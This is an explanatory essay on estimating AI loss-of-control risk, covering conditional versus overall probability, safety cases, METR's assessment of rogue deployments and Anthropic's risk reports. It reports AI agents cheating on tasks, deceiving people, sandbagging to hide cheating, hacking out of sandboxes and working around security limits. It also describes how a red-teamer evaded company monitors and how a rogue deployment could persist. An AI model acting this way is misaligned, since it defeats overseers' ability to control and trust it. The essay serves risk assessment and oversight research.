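# AI loss of control: risk if a model has harmful goals versus overall risk

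## What separates risk given harmful goals from overall risk?

AI loss of control is an outcome in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot reliably correct or stop them. Claims about how likely this is come in two forms. For example, a company might use a model to write and run software. An engineer there who says, "If it had harmful goals, it could not succeed," is making a conditional claim about what would happen if the model had such goals. A colleague who says, "The risk of catastrophe from it is very low," is making a claim about overall risk, which takes into account uncertainty about the model's goals.

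Risk given harmful goals can be high while overall risk is low, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a company gives a model access to all its systems and checks almost nothing it does, but has excellent evidence that the chance of harmful goals is one in a million and that the model is otherwise careful. Catastrophe is then very unlikely, though a model that did have harmful goals would probably succeed. Now suppose the company has designed all its defences against sabotage, with reviewers looking for hidden plots, so that a plotting model would fail. Nobody has guarded against a model that switches off a safety system simply because it was blocking its task. If the model is prone to that, overall risk can be high even though a deliberate plot would fail.

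Harmful goals, which researchers also call misaligned goals, are here aims a model pursues that its developers did not intend and that could lead it to cause serious harm. Whether a model has them is separate from how capable it is. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which is less likely to succeed at persuasion. Safeguards, a third factor, are measures outside the model, such as monitoring, access limits and human review, that make harmful actions harder to complete.

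The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes much the same division in listing three requirements for a loss-of-control scenario: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. The engineer's claim assumes the propensity and is about capabilities and deployment, while the colleague's claim depends on all three.

### The arithmetic

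M stands for "the model has harmful goals" and H for the harm in question. P(M) is the probability that the model has harmful goals, and P(H | M), read "the probability of H given M", is the probability of the harm if it does. Imagine a thousand models that the company could have ended up with, all consistent with everything it knows about the one it has. P(M) is the share of the thousand with harmful goals, and P(H | M) is the share of that group that goes on to cause the harm.

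Every one of the thousand either has harmful goals or lacks them, so the overall risk is the sum of two parts:

P(H) = P(M) × P(H | M) + P(not M) × P(H | not M)

Consider the first part alone. A model with a 1% chance of harmful goals and a 50% chance of success if it has them contributes 0.01 × 0.50, which is 0.5%. A model with a 50% chance of harmful goals and a 1% chance of success contributes 0.50 × 0.01, also 0.5%. The two situations could hardly be less alike. In one, the company is relying on the model's good character, and its safeguards would be a coin toss if that reliance proved mistaken. In the other, the company has a model it has every reason to distrust, inside defences that nearly always hold. Someone who hears only "0.5%" cannot tell which of these they are living with. (The multiplication also needs a chance of success estimated for the models that really would have harmful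 goals, who may be abler or sneakier than the average.)

The remaining term, P(not M) × P(H | not M), covers serious harm from a model with no lasting harmful goal. People often leave it out, perhaps because "loss of control" suggests a scheming machine. If a model without harmful goals still has a 0.2% chance of causing the harm through carelessness, the model with a 1% chance of harmful goals has an overall risk of about 0.7%, and the model with a 50% chance has an overall risk of 0.6%. The second figure is lower because that model is less likely to be free of harmful goals, and the 0.2% applies only in that case. Leaving the term out would understate both risks and make them look equal, at about 0.5%.

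There is evidence that a model without harmful goals can still add to overall risk. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the AI company's assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a model that sometimes ignored instructions and common sense to get around technical obstacles, even when doing so could cause damage. Anthropic found no sign of a hidden goal behind this. The model seemed to be trying to finish its assigned task with too little regard for the constraints. Anthropic still thought it possible, though unlikely, that an extreme case could amount to one of the dangerous outcomes on its list, the kind of outcome a saboteur would want. For example, the model might work around a security restriction and leave a permanent hole, or set up a copy of itself outside monitoring to escape a permissions limit.

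*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) gives a more general reason to expect harm from models without harmful goals. Its experiments split model errors into a consistent part and an inconsistent part. Errors became more inconsistent as chains of reasoning and action grew longer, and smarter models were not reliably more consistent. The paper concludes that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail in ways that match no stable goal. This raises the relative weight of risk from models without harmful goals, but it doesn't establish how large that risk is. A catastrophe often requires many steps to go right in a row, and the paper doesn't show that inconsistent failures would add up to one.

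Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, write that loss of control could be triggered by misalignment but also by what they call pure malfunctions. They expect that malfunctions might still occur occasionally even if someone solved the alignment problem. Sienicki and Sienicki's central thesis in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is that catastrophe requires neither hostility nor an intention to harm, and can also come through human misuse, organisational failure or competitive pressure.

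Analysts draw the boundary of the term differently, which causes problems when a figure from one analysis is used in another. Anthropic's threat model for Mythos Preview includes side effects of misaligned actions, whether or not the model intended them, but excludes "honest mistakes" and deliberate misuse. It therefore covers a rule-breaking shortcut but not an innocent blunder, although both belong under "not M" if M means lasting harmful goals. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the company's August 2026 report still concentrates on intentional harm at the expense of incidental harm. He cites an example from AI safety researcher Nate Soares, in which an AI that is not itself misaligned could produce misaligned subordinate agents by being sloppy about how it launches them.

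*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) multiplies three probabilities: that the model can scheme, that it will if it can, and that it causes an unacceptable outcome if it does. Scheming here means pursuing misaligned goals covertly and strategically. The formula has no term for accidents because the product is the probability that a *scheming* AI causes the outcome. Leaving accidents out is right for that narrower question, and becomes an error only if someone quotes the product as the probability of the outcome from any cause.

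### What one figure says about the other

Since overall risk is a weighted average of P(H | M) and P(H | not M), it has to lie somewhere between them. Rearranging the identity gives the gap exactly:

P(H | M) − P(H) = P(not M) × [P(H | M) − P(H | not M)]

The right-hand side is zero or positive when harm is at least as likely with harmful goals as without them. P(H | M) is then an upper bound on overall risk. The engineer's kind of claim is attractive because a company that could show P(H | M) to be one in a million would not need to estimate P(M).

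Overall risk can exceed the risk given harmful goals, even though a model with harmful goals can presumably make all the same mistakes as any other model and also do deliberate damage. Anthropic considers a model whose misaligned goals lead it to conclude that it must avoid being caught, so it does nothing suspicious for many months, or ever. The company thinks it very unlikely that models up to the level of Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview, were following such a strategy without earlier slips that would have revealed it. But a model biding its time could, in principle, be far more careful than a well-meaning one that cuts corners. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having harmful goals, and the chance that it causes harm in the first month is 0.1% if it has such goals and is biding its time, and 1% if it is well-meaning but careless. Overall risk for the month is then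 0.91%, about nine times the risk given harmful goals.

More commonly, the bound fails because the estimate covers something narrower than P(H | M). "It could not succeed" is normally a claim about deliberate attempts. Tests of whether a model could carry out a sabotage plan are weak evidence about what the same model might break by accident, so they only help estimate the chance of *deliberate* harm given harmful goals. That estimate does not bound overall risk unless someone also bounds the risk from accidents.

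The inference from overall risk, P(H), to risk given harmful goals, P(H | M), is weaker still. P(M) × P(H | M) cannot exceed P(H), so P(H | M) is at most P(H) divided by P(M). If overall risk is 0.5%, a model with harmful goals has at most a 1% chance of success when the chance of harmful goals is 50%, at most 5% when it is 10%, and at most 50% when it is 1%. Once the chance of harmful goals is 0.5% or lower, the limit is 100%. Someone who knows only that overall risk is low, and not P(M), therefore knows nothing useful about whether the safeguards would hold against a model that was trying to beat them. Ratings in words have the same problem. According to Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic moved its estimate for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, and neither phrase can be converted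 into a chance of success.

### What the letters stand for

All of this treats H and M as settled, and in practice they rarely are.

P(H | M), the probability of harm if a model has harmful goals, depends on which harm is meant. A model might have an even chance of spoiling an experiment and a negligible chance of ending civilisation. Official definitions of loss of control also differ in severity, as two quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) show. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The earlier International AI Safety Report requires systems to be outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. If staff could not stop a model for an afternoon, that could meet the first definition but fall well short of the second.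 Stix and colleagues sort outcomes by severity and persistence into "deviation", which is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control, which is costly but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control, which they illustrate with human extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and insist that evidence for severe disruption is not yet evidence for any of these.

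The definition of loss of control also affects how much of the overall risk comes from models without harmful goals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both cases where people passively cede control and cases where AI systems actively undermine it. If H includes a society slowly handing over its decisions to obedient AI systems, much of the risk may come from models with no harmful goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only the active cases in its section on loss of control.

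Anthropic uses yet another H. The six risk pathways in its Mythos Preview assessment are specified routes from a model's action towards serious harm. They end in intermediate events, such as tampering with safety research or poisoning a later model's training data, which are serious because they could make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic gives a relative increase of 50% or more in that likelihood as an example of a very large increase. The probability of reaching the end of a pathway is therefore quite different from the probability of catastrophe. An analyst can also replace the probability of harm with expected harm, which weights each outcome by its size. The identity then has the same form but uses the average harm in each group.

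The definition of M matters as much. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) collects several definitions from the literature. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective. Joe Carlsmith defines misaligned *behaviour*, which is unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. Anthropic's August 2026 report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, defines misalignment more narrowly still, as a property of a single computation in a given context. The choice of definition changes the probabilities even if the model stays the same. Suppose M first means a persistent, concealed and strategic goal, with a 1% probability and a 50% chance of leading to the harm. If M is widened to include milder unintended aims, with a further 19% probability and only a 0.1% chance of leading to the harm, P(M) rises to 20% and P(H | M) falls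 from 50% to about 2.6%. Overall risk doesn't change, because the milder cases were already counted under "not M". Someone could therefore make the conditional risk look reassuringly low by defining harmful goals loosely.

The behavioural definitions hide a further step. Having a goal and acting on it are different events, and a chance of success can start from either. Anthropic's method for Mythos Preview starts from the act: to cause harm the model must attempt the harmful action and the attempt must succeed, and the company assesses the two separately. The last factor in the product that Balesni and colleagues use likewise assumes a model that is already scheming. For deliberate harm,

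P(H | M) = P(attempt | M) × P(H | M and attempt)

so a 20% chance of success given an attempt becomes 2% given the goal, if only one in ten such models would ever make the attempt.

The chance of success also depends on how the model is deployed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* highlights how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it has permission to do. A model with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks, even if their weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) are identical. A change in permissions can therefore make an earlier estimate outdated, even if the model is not retrained.

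A risk report's conclusions also apply only to a particular period. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) describes the state of risk in early summer 2025 and relies largely on evidence up to August 20. The August 2026 report covers Mythos 5 and an internal system known as Model 2, as of July 15. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post that explains the report's reasoning, notes that this date was before Anthropic released Opus 5. Reading the report's rating as an undated statement about "Anthropic's AI" therefore changes the claim.

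### From one action to a lifetime

The remaining choice is the unit of risk. Balesni and colleagues state their product for a model's whole lifecycle, including training, internal use and public release. Other published figures are rates per response or per task, which can differ enormously from a lifecycle figure.

If each action has a small probability p of causing the harm, and the actions are independent of one another, the probability of at least one harmful result in n actions is

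1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at one in a million, the probability is about 0.1% over a thousand actions, 63% over a million, and more than 99.99% over ten million. When the total probability is small, n times p is a close approximation. Balesni and colleagues give reasons to take this seriously for misaligned systems. A deployed model may take a very large number of actions, more than trusted people can practically review, and a short sequence of them could be enough to cause a catastrophe, for instance if the model smuggled out the weights of a system able to develop biological weapons.

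Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview reports that an automated review found the model being dishonest about its damaging workarounds, or making them harder to notice, in less than 0.0002% of completions (individual model responses). That could still mean up to 200 cases in a hundred million completions, though none of them would have to be remotely catastrophic. Estimating a lifetime risk from this rate would require at least two more numbers: the volume of use and the chance that any one case leads to serious harm.

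Repeated attempts can also help the defenders. The LessWrong post describes an argument from the August 2026 report that a model causing harm would probably have to try many times, that many of these attempts would happen where monitoring can see them, that Anthropic would probably detect at least one, and that detection would probably lead to a remedy. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and a separate 50% chance of ending in detection and shutdown, and the model is otherwise free to try again, the chance that it ever succeeds is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.5), or about 0.2%, however long it keeps trying. If the detection rate is only 1%, that chance rises to about 9%. With no detection, the model would eventually succeed if it kept trying. The argument applies only to damage that people can undo afterwards, and Anthropic likewise calls its after-the-fact monitoring unsuitable for unrecoverable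 actions.

Both calculations assume that the risk from each action is independent. For harmful goals this is often wrong. A company may run thousands of copies of a model at once, all with the same weights, so if one copy has a harmful goal, they all do. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model has a flaw which makes each action harmful with probability one in ten thousand, and a 99% chance that it has no flaw and never does harm. The average risk per action is one in a million, as before, and over a million actions the simple formula again gives a 63% chance of at least one harmful act. The true chance is about 1%, because harm occurs only if the model has the flaw, but if it does, there are around a hundred harmful acts. The expected number is one either way. Treating the copies as independent therefore overstates the chance of any harm here and badly understates the chance of many harmful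 acts at once, which matters if defences can withstand one failure but not a hundred. Sienicki and Sienicki raise the same worry about institutions that depend on shared models, where failures may become correlated.

How similarly the copies of a model behave depends on what triggers the misalignment. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so nearly every copy would show it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss, and might affect only a handful of copies. Balesni and colleagues make a related distinction in a footnote. They consider goals that stay consistent across interactions, probably because the weights encode them, to be among the most worrying, while threats from inconsistent schemers would be confined to particular deployments and easier to deal with. Anthropic argues that a bad idea that took hold in one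 copy of Mythos Preview would not spread easily, because the copies communicate mostly through text that monitors or employees can read, and someone would probably notice a message that reached hundreds of copies over a few days. This argument applies only to triggers that spread from copy to copy. Mowshowitz points out that the context in "context-dependent" could be the model's confidence that it is no longer being trained or tested, and many copies could reach that conclusion independently on the same day.

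## What can show that a model with harmful goals would fail?

An engineer who says that a model with harmful goals could not succeed might have any of three reasons: the model cannot plan covertly, it could not cause the harm even if nobody opposed it, or it could do both but the safeguards around it would stop it. People often confuse these reasons, but each needs different evidence, and only the last two lower the chance that an attempt succeeds once the model makes one.

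The three-factor product that Balesni and colleagues set out in 2024, for the chance that a scheming model causes an unacceptable outcome, keeps them apart:

P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(unacceptable outcome | will scheme)

The formula is meant to help developers write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Balesni and colleagues use it to organise the reasoning and warn that any actual numbers would very likely be miscalibrated.

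Scheming Inability, the argument that the model cannot plan covertly, supports a low value for P(can scheme). Two arguments support a low value for the last factor. Harm Inability is the argument that the model could not cause the outcome even without opposition, and Harm Control is the argument that safeguards would prevent it. Arguments about the model's goals address the middle factor. A developer might argue that tests would have exposed a schemer before release, or that the training process was unlikely to produce one.

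Balesni and colleagues use arguments about a model's goals to support a safety case but not as its main basis, because researchers had little agreement on how to make such arguments strong, or whether that was possible. One difficulty is that tests can miss a model that rarely acts on harmful goals. In the paper's invented example, a developer places an agent in 1,000 tempting situations and it behaves well in 99.9% of them. A schemer that acted on only one good opportunity in 10,000 would have about a 90% chance of behaving well in all 1,000 tests, and would then meet many more opportunities in use.

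Showing that a model cannot scheme is also different from showing that it would fail. If the argument is sound, there will be no covert attempt to worry about. But someone who relied only on the model's inability to plot, and then discovered a plot, would have no remaining reason to expect it to fail. (Clumsy concealment does make a schemer easier to catch, but that only helps if somebody is looking, so it belongs with the evidence about safeguards.)

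### The evidence each reassurance needs

Balesni and colleagues define a model as able to scheme if, given a goal and a strong incentive, it can realise that someone with opposing aims has influence over it through oversight, and can then choose and carry out a response. The response could be to play along for now, to evade or disable the oversight, or to change the other party's aims.

They grade this ability by how easily an overseer could notice it. Visible reasoning appears plainly in the model's output. Obfuscated reasoning is also there, but in a form a monitor could miss. Hidden reasoning happens where the monitor cannot see it, for instance entirely inside the model's activations. To argue that a model cannot scheme, a developer must show that it fails well-designed tests of such reasoning. The developer also has to assume that a model without the ability could not cause the same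 harms, which may be false. For example, a person could train a model to plant vulnerabilities in code under certain conditions, as researchers had already done in an experiment, even if the model could not think up the plan itself.

Evidence that a model could not cause the harm even if unopposed comes mainly from capability evaluations. Evaluators break a threat down into the abilities it would require, write tasks that measure those abilities, estimate how likely the model is to complete each task, and combine the estimates. In practice they often leave some of these steps implicit.

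The result depends on complete threat modelling, because evaluators will not test for a route to the harm that they never thought of. Balesni and colleagues note that there is no agreed procedure for showing that a list of threats is complete. The tests must also predict what the model would do in real use, which is hard for tasks that run for days or involve large organisations. Finally, evaluators must draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. This takes good tools, repeated work on the model's mistakes and often further training, and it can still fail if the model underperforms on purpose.

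These assumptions matter so much because failing a test is weaker evidence about a model's abilities than passing one. A model that breaks into a test network can break into networks like it. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have given it poor tools, or the test network may have been unlike the ones that matter.

Once a model could cause the harm without safeguards, the argument has to rest on the safeguards. The evidence then comes from adversarial testing, in which people act as a hostile model would and try to defeat them. This argument depends on all the earlier assumptions and four more. The testers must be better at beating the safeguards than the model would be, or their failure shows little. They must also want to find flaws, and they may be less motivated if a flaw would delay a launch their employer wants. The safeguards must keep working for as long as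 the model is in use. Finally, the model's weights must not be stolen, since a thief could run the model without safeguards.

In the paper's hypothetical example, an AI agent prepares training data for other models. When the developer tells it to corrupt the data in a simulation of its job, it succeeds about half the time, so the developer cannot claim that the agent would be unable to do the harm. The developer argues instead that safeguards would make an attack unlikely to succeed. With safeguards in place, and after several rounds of testing and improvement, an attack has a 0.75% chance of success.

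The figures are invented, but real ones would also depend on assumptions. The 0.75% holds only if the assumptions behind it do. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they fail in a way that restores the agent's original 50% chance of success. Its overall chance is then 0.9 × 0.75% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5.7%. Nearly nine-tenths of that comes from the doubt about the assumptions, so safeguards that did twice as well in testing would barely reduce it.

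### What has changed since 2024

In 2024 developers relied mainly on inability arguments, which Balesni and colleagues expected to become harder to make. They estimated that the best publicly known agents could do tasks that would take a person up to 30 minutes, and some that would take much longer. In their example, they assumed that by early 2026 developers would have agents that could do work that takes a research engineer six to eight hours.

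METR is a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, agents were completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check.

The claim that a model could not cause harm even if nothing opposed it has weakened the most. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. The developers of such agents can no longer claim that their models are incapable of harm on that scale. They might still claim this about a much larger harm, such as permanently taking over a country's infrastructure, but they would need evidence about that particular harm.

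Tests are also becoming less able to show what models cannot do. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's document of that name, describes Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research as saturated, meaning that models score too close to the top for the results to reveal much about their limits. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports the same difficulty for public models, whose AI research abilities are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Saturated tests cannot support an argument that a model is incapable, though they can still show that it is capable.

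The claim that models cannot plan covertly has held up better in some respects than in others. Models can clearly reason about being watched. In one case Rob Wiblin recounts in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a model obtained the answer key for its task and deliberately submitted a worse answer, reasoning that a perfect score might reveal the cheating. This is close to the visible grade of scheming ability, although the model was only trying to pass a task.

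Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, writes that the recent incidents left a great deal of evidence in reasoning traces and logs, and that current AIs still seem relatively bad at concealing misbehaviour from human reviewers. So models have become able to do some kinds of serious damage before becoming able to hide it well. For those hacks, a developer would have been wrong to infer that a model was harmless because it was bad at concealment, and probably also wrong to infer that it was stealthy because it was good at hacking.

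Poor concealment may not last, or may become harder to confirm. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research and an author of the 2024 paper, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), an account of that testimony, Hobbhahn argues that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are degrading.

### METR's graded answer

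METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines this question at real companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which had an assessment window from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). Each also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR assessed companies rather than individual models at release, so the exercise could cover unreleased models and the safeguards around them.

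METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could launch a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working by themselves although no person has approved this or knows about it, and how robust they could make it. It divided the evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether attempts could succeed, given safeguards). In Apollo's terms, means covers the ability both to do harm and to conceal it, and opportunity mostly concerns safeguards. Motive is close to Apollo's middle factor, the chance that a model will scheme, but also includes overreach that involves no hidden long-term plan.

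METR assessed the agents' means using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks and the companies' own accounts of how they used agents. The agents were strong at engineering but much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. 80,000 Hours reports that in one test, the best internal Anthropic models scored near chance at distinguishing effective strategies for subverting the company's monitoring from ineffective ones.

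The evidence on motive was less reassuring, although it did not suggest that agents wanted to take over. When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had. On one programming task that METR had made hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent taking egregious action to gain long-term power. Wiblin explains that an agent might start a rogue deployment because it wants more computing power to complete its assignment. A model could do that without having lasting harmful goals.

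As for opportunity, the companies' monitoring had caught many real cases of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile model and got past the monitors with modest effort. METR says the monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had also covered Rein's notes and brainstorming.

An AI model's nearest equivalent to those notes is its chain of thought, which monitors can read. METR had information about the models' architecture showing that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of serial reasoning without a chain of thought. This is stronger evidence than a failed test because it concerns how the models are built, which a model cannot distort by performing badly on purpose. The written reasoning may still be dishonest, and METR ran separate experiments on how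 misleading it could be.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. However, they could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. According to Wiblin, Rein found that a rogue deployment at Anthropic could have had roughly enough computing power to run one copy of an existing frontier model.

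Whether the model could succeed therefore depends on what counts as success. METR concludes that it could plausibly gain a foothold that lasts until somebody looks properly, but could not run a large operation that survives a determined response. A yes-or-no summary would mislead because it would leave out one of these conclusions.

The claim that agents could plausibly start a small deployment is partly about motive, but the claim that they could not make it highly robust is about missing means, so it would apply even to a model that badly wanted to. This second claim does assume a company that investigates and treats what it finds as urgent. By Wiblin's account, Rein estimated that a rogue model at Anthropic would be caught within days, or at most weeks, because achieving anything meaningful would take many actions. The same model might last a good deal longer in a less attentive company.

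The terms of the pilot weaken the evidence somewhat. Companies could redact non-public information, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public learning of it, for instance to hide embarrassing results. The reassuring half of the finding therefore applies only to the companies that stayed. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It still stands by its conclusions. The embedded testing took place only at Anthropic, so there is less evidence on opportunity for the other three companies.

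### Why the answer expires

METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months. That could happen without a dramatic breakthrough, because a moderate gain in reliability at each step can turn a long plan that would almost certainly fail into one that would probably succeed. As Wiblin explains, an agent that wanted to spread and avoid shutdown for weeks would have to get many steps right in a row with no catastrophic mistake. Suppose the plan has 20 independent steps, all of which must work. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the plan about 1% of the time. At 90% per step, it completes the plan 12% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, because real plans allow for some recovery from errors.

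A conditional claim holds for one model, with one level of access, under one set of safeguards. Assessments sometimes state which models they cover. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines a different risk in Anthropic's February report, states that both the report and the review cover only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Neither applies to Claude Mythos Preview. An assessment can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change, because people keep finding better ways to draw out what it can do.

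Access changes as companies hand over more work. Hobbhahn writes that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development by the end of September 2026, up from under 1% in February, when METR's assessment window opened. Access also differs between companies. Wiblin reports that Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to model weights, Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and Meta had no publicly known equivalent.

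Safeguards can become weaker or stronger after they are tested, so an old finding can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Balesni and colleagues point out that human reviewers may grow less vigilant after long periods without incidents, and that a scheming model might learn about the measures used against it. But companies also fix weaknesses that testers find, as Anthropic did within a day for one that Rein discovered.

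Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). This is reasonable for small updates, and it saves a company from repeating the full assessment for each one. But someone still has to establish that a new model falls within the scope, and where that depends on the model's abilities, saturated tests are a poor guide.

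METR published the Frontier Risk Report in May, two months after the assessment window closed, and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026. As of 5 December, no second report appears to have come out. METR's *Updates* page lists narrower work from the autumn, including a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring and reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators again had extensive access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. None of this work shows whether the spring finding still holds for all four companies.

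The later reviews also assess risk as of particular dates. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this judgement on 5 November, nearly four months later.

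Forecasts can't easily replace repeated testing. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who led the spring report, doubts that anyone can confidently bound the risk even over a few months. The main reason, given in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), is that nobody knows whether using AI systems to improve AI will suddenly produce far more powerful systems. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends that independent evaluators work inside companies continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. On that schedule, two more reports would have followed METR's mid-March finding by the start of December.

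## How is an overall risk rating built?

Rating overall risk requires judging how likely a model is to have harmful goals, as well as what it could do if it had them. Published assessments include that likelihood at different stages, some as a number and others in words.

### Six premises multiplied together

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which estimates the risk step by step. It sets out six premises about the world up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. The premises concern AI systems that have advanced abilities, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power.

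| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
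| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first two premises, about whether the systems exist at all, have a combined probability of 52%. Harmful goals enter in the third and fourth premises, which together come to 26%, and the last two come to 38%. The 38% depends on a demanding condition, that AI systems have already sought power and done enormous damage. Someone who thinks alignment will be easy can therefore accept the 38% and still reject the overall 5% as too high.

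By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Modest changes to the individual figures can double a product like this. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five and raising the last to 100% gives 12.7%, while subtracting ten points from all six gives 1.6%.

A common objection is that splitting a claim into many steps lowers the final estimate. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to assign probabilities near 100% to anything uncertain, so each extra step lowers the product. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, and twelve give 7%. People also tend to judge each step as though the earlier ones were still in doubt. By Carlsmith's fifth premise, the reader should be assuming that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage against their makers' wishes. Control has proved very hard in that scenario,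 and the estimate should reflect that. A catastrophe could also happen without every premise being true. For instance, safe systems might be easy to build, but a careless company might deploy an unsafe one anyway.

The reply is that multiplying probabilities does not itself bias the result. If each probability is truly conditional on the earlier premises, the number of steps does not change the product. Assuming the earlier premises can also lower a later probability, since a trillion-dollar disaster would alarm governments into acting. A long chain should be checked against an estimate of the same outcome made in one or two steps, and any disagreement should be traced to the premise responsible. Routes to the outcome that skip a premise are a separate problem and need their own terms in the calculation.

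### Attempt and success

Anthropic based its overall risk rating for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, on separate judgements of whether the model would attempt any of six risk pathways and whether an attempt would succeed. The first judgement accounts for harmful goals and for the chance that a model without them takes a damaging shortcut. Anthropic did not express the overall risk as a percentage.

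For that pillar, the company started from its experience with earlier models, which had shown no sign of coherent harmful goals in heavy use. This experience counted for less because of the jump in ability from Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then considered whether training could have produced such goals, looking for training environments (the tasks on which a model practises) that rewarded the model for optimising the world beyond its task, or in which gaining resources and influence would help it score well. No environment scored highly on these criteria, and a manual review of the highest-scoring ones found nothing concerning. However, Anthropic's broader screening for flawed environments had missed some, so these results are only moderate evidence that training did not produce harmful goals.

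Tests of the finished model found no coherent harmful goals either. Anthropic considered three explanations: the model has no such tendencies, it has them and hid them, or it has them and the tests did not trigger them. The company thought hiding was unlikely because Mythos Preview did not seem good enough at keeping secrets or reasoning out of sight. It could not fully rule out that the tests had missed such tendencies, since no assessment covers every situation a model will encounter. But the tests included real internal use, which probably contained opportunities relevant to every pathway. The company concluded with "moderate confidence" that the model would not attempt any of these pathways.

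On the second pillar, Anthropic expected its monitoring to produce evidence of egregious behaviour on most pathways. It knew the monitors had weaknesses, but thought the model was unlikely to exploit them without knowing about them or having a way to practise. It was less confident in barriers that act immediately. For its most autonomous internal uses, the company relied on either sandboxes, which isolate a model from other systems, or classifiers, which block suspicious actions. It thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of these.

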